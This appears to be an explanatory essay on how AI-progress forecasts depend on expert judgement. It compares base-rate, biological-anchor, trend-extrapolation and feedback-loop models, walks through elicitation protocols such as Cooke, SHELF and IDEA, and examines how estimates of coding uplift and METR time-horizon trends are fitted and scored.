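# Comparing rival models of AI progress when their priors rest mainly on expert judgement

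## What the rival models are and where judgement enters them

AI forecasters estimate when AI systems will reach stated levels of capability and how quickly they will improve afterwards. They use models, which are trend lines or sets of equations that turn data on computing power, test scores and research effort into probabilities for when those levels will be reached. The data cover only some of the inputs a model needs, so people estimate the rest by judgement. Much of the disagreement between published forecasts comes from differences in these estimates.

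Forecasts from August 2026 give an idea of how large the effect of judgement is. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, maintains a simulation of AI progress called the AI Futures Model. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each used it to forecast when the Automated Coder (AC) will arrive. The AC is defined as AI for which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The three work together and use the same model and measurements.

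| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians lie 26 months apart, and their 90% dates lie forty years apart. Politics does not explain the gap, since all three assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Nor is the case unusual. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of forecasting methods from the research organisation RAND, report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. (Language models drafted most of the review's text under human direction and checking. It is a synthesis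 of existing work, with no new data.)

### What the models measure and what they predict

Many of these forecasts rely on the time horizon, a measurement from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to complete software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task several times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the researchers fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the agent's success rate against the human working time, and find the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. This is a measure of task difficulty, and agents usually finish much faster than people do. GPT-5's chance of success also varied widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between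 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. A developer who uses ten times as much computation as last year, with algorithms that need a third as much for the same result, has thirty times the effective compute. Deciding what counts as the same result requires some measure of capability, so effective compute is never purely physical.

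The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can serve as that measure. Any one benchmark is informative only for a while, because early models fail all of it and later ones solve all of it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks using item-response theory, which estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together from all the scores. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through the tests and models that connect them. The units are arbitrary and are set by fixing the scores of two models. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, gives these scores as 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. In August 2026 the AI Futures team put the frontier at 161, rising by 15 points a year. Their model assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds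 the same number of ECI points. Epoch's estimates rise roughly in a straight line over time, although the method uses no information about dates or computation. This lends the assumption some support over the range observed so far.

Two milestones come after AC. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is AI that can do all AI research, making human researchers obsolete. By November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues thought SAR would likely arrive in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of cognitive work.

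Timelines are forecasts of when AI reaches such levels. Takeoff is the period after AI begins to automate AI research, and takeoff forecasts concern how fast capabilities grow during it. A forecaster can combine any timeline with any takeoff speed, for example AC in 2035 with TED-AI a few months later, or AC in 2027 followed by ten years of gradual improvement.

### Four families of model

Base-rate models use how often events of a similar kind happen to estimate when AI will reach a milestone, without considering how AI works. The forecaster picks a reference class and counts trials and successes to get a probability per year. In the textbook version, Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials after *n* trials without one is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). If every year from 1956, the usual birth date of the field, to the end of 2025 counts as a failed attempt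 at human-level AI, the 70 failures give 10/81, or about 12%, for the following decade. If the count starts in 2012, when deep neural networks took over image recognition, the 14 failures give 10/25, or 40%. The difference comes entirely from the choice of start date. The estimate also doesn't depend on how close the latest systems have come to human level.

A second approach uses the human brain as an anchor to estimate how much computation advanced AI would need. The best-known example, Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report of 2020, combines estimates of the brain's computing capacity with projections of hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency to produce a distribution over the year in which available computation meets the requirement. Cotra's median fell around 2050. Sarma and colleagues note that compute and algorithms then improved faster than she had assumed, and that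 analyses with updated trends put the central estimate of compute-based models around 2030. They object to these models' reliance on the brain because estimates of its capacity vary by orders of magnitude and nobody has demonstrated that matching it would be enough.

Trend extrapolation fits an assumed curve to a series of capability scores, without reference to the brain, and gives the date at which the curve crosses a chosen level. METR found that time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. If that pace held, agents would manage week-long projects by the late 2020s; at the faster recent pace, Sarma and colleagues put the date as early as late 2026 or early 2027. Trends can also be plotted against training computation instead of time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reports a roughly linear relation between the logarithms of time horizon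 and training computation within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. A calendar trend and a compute trend can fit past data equally well but diverge as soon as growth in computation slows.

The most elaborate models simulate a feedback loop in which AI does part of the work of AI research, research speeds up, and the better AI that results does a larger part. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model and the AI Futures Model are both of this kind. Their inputs are projected computation and staff, the share of research work that AI can do at each capability level, and the rate at which further progress gets harder. Their output is a whole trajectory, which includes dates for several milestones and often the speed of takeoff. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa's version, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), has eight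 and covers only timelines. Its median date for near-complete automation of AI research is in 2032.

### Bayes' rule, parameters and structure

How far should shared data pull two forecasters together? Bayes' rule gives the answer. In odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is what someone believes before seeing the data. The likelihood is how probable the data are under a hypothesis, and the likelihood ratio compares that probability under two hypotheses. The posterior is what the person believes after combining the prior with the likelihood.

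Suppose one hypothesis holds that time horizons double every four months, and its rival that they double every seven. A new AI system has a horizon that was 60% likely under the fast hypothesis and 20% likely under the slow one, so the likelihood ratio is 3. A forecaster who began at even odds moves to 3 to 1, or from 50% to 75% for fast growth. A colleague who began at 1 to 9 moves to 3 to 9, or from 10% to 25%. Both reasoned correctly from the same evidence, yet the gap between them grew from 40 to 50 percentage points. Five independent results of this strength would take them to above 99% and about 96%. Priors therefore dominate when there are only one or two such results, but matter little once there is plenty of evidence that discriminates between the hypotheses.

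In practice the ratio is often close to 1. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It attributes the rise to a temporary expansion of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that will slow once this training takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. Someone else may think the faster pace is permanent. Both views make the measurements so far about equally probable, so the measurements barely change either person's odds.

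The four-month and seven-month hypotheses differ in a parameter, a number inside a model. A model's structure is the set of quantities it contains and the equations that link them. Forecasters handle uncertainty about parameters with Monte Carlo simulation, running the model many times with inputs drawn from probability distributions. The resulting spread of dates does not reflect uncertainty about the structure. For instance, until the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Model let improved algorithms take effect without allowing time to train a new system on them. Resampling the parameters could not have revealed this omission. When the team added the training step, the modelled takeoff became somewhat slower.

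The border between the two is not always sharp. In the AI Futures Model, one parameter determines whether growth is exponential or superexponential by setting how long each doubling of the time horizon takes relative to the one before. Growth is exponential if the parameter is exactly 1, but at 0.9 infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the length of the first, so the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. A main author of METR's time horizon paper wrote that there is little data on this parameter and that it can move the forecast for the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

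### Where forecasters have to judge

Modellers choose a model's structure first, and data rarely determine that choice. Kwa left time horizons out of his model because he considers them too poorly defined to rely on so heavily. He also assumed that AI approaches full automation of AI research without ever reaching it. In the larger AI Futures Model, the curve for coding automation levels off at 105% of tasks by default, which ensures that it passes 100% at some point. Kwa calls the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary. He considers his own assumptions mostly conservative, and takes the two models' broadly similar results as a sign that the larger model's conclusions still hold when the model is simplified. The similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because he derived his model from the larger one and, by his account, his model's inputs are "basically educated guesses" that he gathered from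 other timelines models and from asking around.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors favour a model with three parameters for coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up programmers. They assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at AC. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts AC in May 2028. The evidence for today's uplift ranges from a METR study that found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR itself thinks is biased low, to an internal Anthropic survey that averaged 4. Anthropic's surveys implied a doubling time of about two months, or about 3.5 after a correction for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo settled on five, partly in deference to colleagues who felt that growth is slower. A doubling time of 3.5 months would give November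 2027, and ten months would give early 2030. That range is as wide as the gap between his August forecast and Lifland's.

Someone must also decide which measured level counts as the milestone. Lifland and colleagues concede that it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does. The METR author goes further and questions what a three-year horizon means, because every task in the suite is self-contained, while most human work that lasts months involves other people. If horizons double every seven months, a requirement ten times longer delays AC by almost two years. The forecast is less sensitive to the uplift threshold. Kokotajlo used an uplift of 20 at AC, while the full AI Futures Model implies 32, and at his doubling time the higher figure adds less than four months. This is a good reason to prefer uplift, though METR can measure time horizons far more directly.

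Forecasters must finally judge how much to believe the finished model. They publish an all-things-considered forecast, which adjusts the model's output for what the model leaves out. The adjustments in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* differ in both direction and size. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because extrapolations of uplift, time horizon and company revenue had produced nearly the same answer. He also moved his date for AC one month earlier, because progress at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027* would bring AC in mid-2027. Lifland moved his date later to allow for undiscovered mistakes and shortages of training data. He had done the same with the group's previous model and thinks he was right to. Halstead found the output overconfident and cut his probability of AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. The agreement between Kokotajlo's three extrapolations may justify less confidence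 than he drew from it, because one person chose the inputs to all three. The team mostly avoided looking at results while choosing inputs, but acknowledges that it may still have leaned towards its existing views without noticing.

### Why the data leave these judgements open

The record is short, and it has become less precise for the newest models, which matter most. METR's series begins with models from 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the organisation re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models when it moved to a larger set of tasks, partly because some of the older ones were no longer available. For Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded from this estimate that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration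 of the preceding months was real. METR now labels all measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) describes the capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure". Simulations are also hard to test against past data. Kwa would have liked to test his model on data from before 2026, but AI automated very little AI research before 2025, so the model's central effect hardly appears in the data.

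None of the milestones has occurred yet, so there is no past Automated Coder from which to measure the associated time horizon or uplift, and no forecaster has a track record of dating such events. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts and of independent validation for the most influential models among the field's main weaknesses. They also find that surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all shifted towards earlier dates. They read this as a stronger signal than any one method gives, but agreement on the direction of the shift still leaves the date very uncertain.

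Forecasts also disagree because they define the event differently. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and for the full automation of labour it was 2116. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the community's median for artificial general intelligence was about 2033 in early 2026, under criteria less demanding than many definitions. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed and when it affects society. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts general AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. A comparison of models therefore has to begin by checking that their dates refer to the same event. Kokotajlo and Lifland share a definition, so differences in definition explain none of their disagreement.

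Even the choice of record is disputed. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing far shorter tasks than extrapolations of METR's benchmark imply, and that the gap widened between June and October 2026. METR also cautions that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary jobs and that agents do worse on messy ones. A forecaster who accepts Naam's argument can start from a lower level, assume slower growth, or require a longer benchmark horizon before declaring AC, and each choice gives a different date.

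## How expert judgement is turned into a prior

Statisticians call this process elicitation. An analyst defines the quantity, asks an expert for a few points on a probability distribution, fits a curve through them and shows the expert what the curve implies. If there are several experts, the analyst also combines their curves. The result can serve as a prior for a date or for a parameter such as a doubling time.

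The definition has to be precise enough that all the forecasters have the same event in mind, and it isn't always. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model's supplementary materials implied that its authors' forecasts allowed for non-technical delays such as government intervention, but some of the authors were assuming no such delays. Lifland and colleagues have since adopted that assumption for all their forecasts, but anyone who compared their earlier dates may have been comparing answers to different questions. For the Automated Coder (AC), experts also have to judge a hypothetical, because no company is likely to face an actual choice between its engineers and its AI tools.

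### From three quantiles to a curve

Few people can specify a whole probability distribution directly, so analysts ask for quantiles, such as the dates by which the expert thinks there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the event will have happened. Many analysts ask for the 10% and 90% dates first, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it.

Kokotajlo's forecast for AC works as an example. His three dates (January 2027, November 2027 and April 2030) were 5, 15 and 44 months away when he published them in mid-August 2026. The median is 3 times the lower figure and the upper figure is 2.9 times the median. Near-equal ratios like these suit a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The 10% and 90% points of a bell curve lie 1.28 standard deviations either side of its centre, which gives both parameters:

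μ = ln 15 = 2.71

σ = (ln 44 − ln 5) / (2 × 1.28) = 0.85

The fitted curve puts the outer quantiles at 5.1 and 44.5 months, almost exactly where Kokotajlo put them.

The analyst then tells the expert what else the curve implies. On this curve, AC is most likely to arrive around late March 2027, well before the median, while the mean date is about June 2028. There is a 7% chance that AC has still not arrived at the end of 2030. If it hasn't arrived by April 2030, there is a 50% chance that it arrives by September 2031. The expert might well object to this last implication, because a failure to reach AC by 2030 could mean that current methods had stalled, and then the remaining wait should be much longer than 17 months. The expert would then revise the quantiles, or the analyst would choose another curve.

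The choice of curve matters most in the part of the distribution that the experts were not asked about. The table compares the lognormal with two alternatives that have the same 10%, 50% and 90% points but heavier tails.

| Distribution of the waiting time | 99% chance of AC by | Chance that AC takes over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | August 2035 | 0.7% |
| Log-logistic | October 2038 | 1.5% |
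| Log-Student *t*, 3 degrees of freedom | early 2052 | 2.6% |

We can't tell from the three stated dates which row is right. The difference hardly matters for a question about the next three years. But if a decision depends on whether AC could take more than a decade, the analyst's choice of formula largely determines the answer. Asking for a 99% date as well would help, though people find it hard to judge probabilities that extreme.

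Lifland's forecast doesn't fit a lognormal. His 10%, 50% and 90% dates were 10, 41 and 530 months away. In a lognormal, the ratio of the second to the first would equal the ratio of the third to the second, but his ratios are about 4 and 13. A lognormal through his first two dates reaches 90% in August 2040, thirty years before the date he gave. One through his first and last dates moves his median from January 2030 to September 2032. A mixture of two curves would fit better, with one for a world in which current methods reach AC fairly soon and another for a world in which they don't. AI Futures publishes its authors' complete curves, so they don't have to be reconstructed, but most surveys provide only three numbers per person.

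### How much the wording of a survey matters

The survey behind the 2047 and 2116 medians is of this kind. Grace and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected answers in 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They fitted a gamma distribution, another standard curve for waiting times, to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve crosses 50% in 2047, so that year depends on the fitting as well as on the answers.

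The two dates are for nearly the same milestone. High-level machine intelligence means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour means that, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply. Machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the second milestone should come at about the same time as the first, or earlier. The surveyed researchers put it 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But the definition requires only that such machines could be built, and respondents were instructed to consider feasibility, not adoption. Perhaps many of them still read "automation" as something that happens in workplaces. They had also just considered individual jobs, which may have reminded them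 of the hardest ones to automate.

Grace and colleagues also tested the question format by asking some respondents for the year in which a milestone would reach a given probability, and others for the probability that it would happen within a given number of years. The format shouldn't matter to someone with a single coherent distribution in mind, because whoever gives 2045 as the 50% date should also give 50% as the chance by 2045. But respondents asked for probabilities gave answers that implied later dates. The survey assigned the formats at random, so a difference between the two groups of people can't explain this. Sarma and colleagues put the effect of framing within one definition at 10 to 15 years.

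The framing effect is about as large as the survey's most widely reported finding, that the median for high-level machine intelligence had moved 13 years closer since 2022, to 2047. (The median for full automation moved 48 years closer, from 2164 to 2116.) The 13-year shift is still more trustworthy than the date, because both surveys used the same wording and any constant bias cancels out. A forecaster who bases a prior on 2047 should widen it by at least the size of the framing effect. By late 2026 the estimate is also three years out of date.

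The prior also depends on which experts are asked. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, have generally been more sceptical of early dates than AI specialists. But Samotsvety, a forecasting group that includes many superforecasters, gave earlier dates than the specialists did. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys a standing panel repeatedly, which makes it easier to tell whether results changed because experts changed their minds or because different people answered. The panel had 339 experts at its launch in November 2025. In answers given before 2026, they assigned an average probability of 23% to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks, and 28% to a slow scenario in which AI remains a useful assistant.

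### Protocols from other fields

Engineers and scientists who estimate rare or unprecedented events have developed stricter procedures than a questionnaire. Roger Cooke's classical model, which risk analysts have applied to nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions, weights experts by their performance on a test. Each expert states 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the quantities of interest and for a set of calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the expert does not. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers fall below the lowest quantile, 45% in each of the two middle intervals and 5% above the highest. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

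Suppose two experts each answer 20 calibration questions. With perfect calibration, two true answers would fall outside an expert's 90% ranges. The first expert has four outside, split evenly between too high and too low, and gets a calibration score of 0.62. The second has eight outside and scores 0.006. The analyst multiplies each score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, so that experts can't do well by giving uselessly wide ranges, and usually drops anyone below a cut-off. Narrower ranges rarely make up for a hundredfold difference in calibration, so the second expert has almost no influence.

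Analysts can test whether this beats a plain average by computing weights from some of the calibration questions and testing them on the others. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method*, tried this on a small set of past studies and found no convincing advantage. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, used 33 more recent studies and found that performance weights did better in most of them. Cooke is not a neutral judge of his own method, but the later test is larger.

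The other two well-known protocols rely more on discussion. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts read the same dossier of evidence, write down their quantiles privately and then debate the differences. A facilitator helps them agree on one distribution that a rational, impartial observer of the debate might hold. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each expert gives a lowest value, a highest value and a best guess, and says how confident they are in the range. The experts then see each other's anonymous answers, discuss them and revise their own in private. The analyst averages the revised answers. The group doesn't have to agree, so its most senior member has less power over the result.

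AI forecasters could adopt SHELF or IDEA now. Cooke's model is harder to apply because good calibration questions are scarce. They should resemble the real question, but no one has yet observed an Automated Coder or anything beyond it. Questions about past benchmark scores are unsuitable because forecasters in this field know the published record well. Questions about next year's scores are better, and LEAP includes many short-range questions whose answers will eventually show who is well calibrated. But skill at predicting a benchmark twelve months ahead may not carry over to judging how fast research becomes harder once AI does most of it.

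In early 2025, METR ran an experiment that posed something like a calibration question for one input that experts judge, AI's effect on how long software tasks take. It asked 16 software developers how much AI had changed the time they spent on tasks, and also measured the change. On average, the developers overestimated the benefit by about 40 percentage points.

### A judged input: coding uplift

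Kokotajlo estimates current coding uplift at 2, which is between an experimental range of 1.04 to 1.2 and an average of 4 from a staff survey. These figures differ so much partly because they measure different things.

The low range comes from a randomised experiment that METR (2026) reported in February. Fifty-seven open-source developers listed over 800 tasks they intended to do, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Ten of the developers had taken part in the early 2025 experiment, which found that AI made tasks take 19% longer. This time, AI cut task time by 18% for those ten and by 4% for the 47 newcomers, which means they worked 1.22 (1/0.82) and 1.04 (1/0.96) times as fast, respectively. Both confidence intervals extend to tasks taking 9% longer with AI, so neither result rules out zero or negative uplift.

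METR has good reason to distrust these numbers. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others refused to take part, and one participant completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. The experiment therefore lost the people and the work that AI helps most, and this problem gets worse as the tools improve. METR calls its estimate a likely lower bound and the data very weak evidence for how much uplift has grown.

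The figure of 4 comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model the company released only to selected organisations in April 2026. About 130 employees answered a poll on Slack. Their answers varied widely, and 4 is roughly the geometric mean, which reduces the effect of a few very large answers. A poll of 16 staff about an earlier model had produced an ordinary average of 2.52. An ordinary average is never below the geometric mean of the same answers, so using the same kind of average for both polls would probably show faster growth.

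In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt objected that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what the 4 meant. It might mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, that AI is worth as much as having four times as many staff, or that AI is worth as much as having the existing staff do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The third claim is much stronger than the other two. It is stronger than the first because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, so the time saved on last week's work overstates what they gained. It is stronger than the second because additional staff get in each other's way. Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that the multiplier in the third sense was about 1.55 for all technical work and 1.75 for research engineering.

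A larger survey shows how much the definition matters. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much faster they worked with AI and how much more valuable their work had become. The median answer was a factor of 3 for speed and 1.4 to 2 for value, depending on the wording. If Anthropic's staff were thinking of speed, and the same ratio of value to speed holds for them, their factor of 4 corresponds to a factor of 1.9 to 2.7 in value. This correction is crude, but the result is close to Kokotajlo's figure.

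Even the value figures may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier experiment, though they may also have overcorrected for it. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts could be over-represented.

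The survey also bears on how fast uplift grows. On one question, the median respondent recalled an uplift of 1.3 in March 2025, reported 2 for March 2026 and expected 2.5 for March 2027. Uplift minus 1, the quantity that Kokotajlo extrapolates, therefore rose from 0.3 to 1 in a year, doubling about every seven months. The forecast implies that the next doubling will take around 20 months, whereas Kokotajlo assumed five. His figure is for programmers at leading AI companies, who get better tools sooner, so both could be right, but respondents expected a slowdown that his model rules out.

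Two other methods avoid asking people directly how productive they feel. In February, METR (2026) used transcripts of seven of its technical staff working with a coding agent to estimate that the agent made them 1.5 to 13 times faster on the tasks they gave it. Because the estimate covers only those tasks, METR treats it as a soft upper bound on their overall uplift. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on a survey that asked the company's researchers what they would trade to keep coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power. If a team with agents and 60% of its people is worth as much as a full team without agents, then having agents is equivalent to multiplying headcount by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. A trade is easier to picture than a world without AI, but this one was hypothetical.

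Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as close to a lower bound, discounted the staff survey and weighed the rest of the evidence informally. A mechanical version would take 1.04 and 4 as the 10% and 90% points of a lognormal distribution, whose median is √(1.04 × 4) = 2.04. This agrees with his figure, but the agreement depends on the choice of scale. Applying the same procedure to uplift minus 1 gives end points of 0.04 and 3, and the median uplift drops to 1.35. Either scale can be defended. Without a reason to prefer one, a prior for uplift in mid-2026 should cover at least the range from 1.35 to 2 and extend well above 2.

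By November the upper end looked more relevant. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff with access to the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average, double the figure from a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't add up to an equal gain for the company. But METR also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up overall progress 1.7-fold.

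A speed-up in progress requires a larger speed-up in labour, because computing power matters as well. The formula in the Redwood Research essay makes the conversion explicit. It assumes that algorithms account for two-thirds of progress, and that algorithmic progress rises with the speed of labour to the power 0.55 when computing power stays fixed. For staff who work *X* times as fast:

speed of overall progress = 1/3 + 2/3 × *X*^0.55

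A speed-up of 1.7 then implies staff working about 3.7 times as fast. Greenblatt also finds exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 plausible, which give 2.8 and 11. All three figures are far above the 1.55 he guessed in the spring, though the models in use had improved since then. Anthropic's system card assumed a weaker link between labour uplift and progress, and said that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift its staff reported. Under Greenblatt's formula, it would take only a little over 5. Even if labour uplift were measured perfectly, converting it into a rate of progress would still require judgement.

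Outsiders can do little to check the new estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Forecasters who adopt METR's conclusion therefore rely on the judgement of a few people who saw the data, and METR says these people are very unsure how to interpret it.

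### Experts who rely on each other

Forecasters also rely on one another. Kokotajlo lengthened his doubling time for uplift minus 1 from the staff polls' 3.5 months to five, partly in deference to his colleagues Lifland and Greenblatt. His figure of 2 for present uplift drew on Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole. Greenblatt describes his own formula as basically a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, worked out what METR's assessment implies, with modelling help from Greenblatt and comments from Kokotajlo and Lifland. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the people in this field "a small world".

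Deferring to well-informed colleagues is sensible for each forecaster and probably improves their individual forecasts, but it causes problems when somebody else averages the published forecasts. Suppose three forecasters privately favour doubling times of 3, 6 and 6 months, for an average of 5. The first hears what the others think and publishes 4.5. The average of the published figures is then 5.5, because the first forecaster's evidence counts for half as much as it did. The three also appear to agree more than they do.

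Shared sources have a similar effect even if nobody defers. If *n* experts are equally reliable and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, their average is only as accurate as that of this many independent experts:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.5, ten experts provide as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred provide as much as 1.98. Adding more experts never raises this number above 2. Nobody has measured the correlation among AI forecasters, but it is unlikely to be small because they use the same METR data, the same company surveys and, in several cases, the same model.

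One mistake can move many forecasts at once. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Kokotajlo leaned towards caution partly because of Greenblatt. His August model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one he and his colleagues inferred in November. His own reading of the staff polls would have brought him closer to the November estimate.

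Forecasters can reduce this problem by writing down their estimates before they talk to each other, as SHELF and IDEA require, and publishing them alongside the final ones. Kokotajlo came close to this when he explained why he had moved from 3.5 months to five, so a reader who wants only his own evidence, without his colleagues', can use the lower figure. Readers can't make this separation with large surveys. Respondents may have read the same forecasts and watched the same prediction markets, and their answers don't show how many of them reached a date independently.

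## Scoring rival growth curves against the same data

Once experts have stated priors over growth curves, shared data should help to choose between the curves. Researchers have fitted straight lines, upward-bending curves and S-shaped curves to METR's series of time horizons. They disagree about which is best, partly because they score the curves differently. One method measures how far a curve lies from the data used to fit it, and another measures how well it predicts data left out of the fit. A third, the Bayes factor, compares how probable the data were under each hypothesis, averaged over that hypothesis's prior. These methods can rank the same two curves in opposite orders.

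### From task results to a trend line

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's method. They model an agent's chance of success at a task as

*p* = σ(β(ln *h* − ln *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*)

Here *t* is the human working time for the task, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half. An agent with a two-hour horizon and a β of 1 succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve:

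80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/β)

This is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and about a tenth of it if β is 0.6.

For each agent, METR finds the *h* and β that make that agent's successes and failures most probable. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who completed it, or a researcher's estimate if nobody did. Some tasks are variants of one another, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family.

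The second step fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, which assumes exponential growth. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. They trust this slope more than any single horizon, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers every agent's horizon together and leaves the slope much the same.

A straight line explained at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, while linear growth in raw hours and hyperbolic growth both fitted poorly. The team had only 12 frontier models and thought curves with more parameters would probably fit noise.

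Another reason for leaving out S-shaped curves, or sigmoids, which rise towards a ceiling, was that a sigmoid far below its ceiling is almost the same as an exponential. At 10% of its ceiling, a sigmoid is 10% below the exponential it began on, and at 30% it is 30% below. METR's horizon estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, which is more than enough to hide these gaps. METR warns that small differences in the early data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

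### Error on the fitted data

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, which corresponds to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

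The choice of scale accounts for much of this gap. Squared error in minutes depends almost entirely on the models with the longest horizons. A curve that put GPT-2's horizon at two minutes instead of about two seconds would be wrong by a factor of 60, but would add only 4 to the sum of squared errors. Missing Codex-Max's 173 minutes by 20% would add about 1,200. On a logarithmic scale, the GPT-2 error is almost six doublings and the Codex-Max error about a quarter of one. METR's exponential minimises error on the logarithmic scale, where an early model counts as much as a recent one. Ge and colleagues chose their sigmoid to minimise squared error in minutes, then scored both curves the same way. The sigmoid also has three parameters, while the exponential has two.

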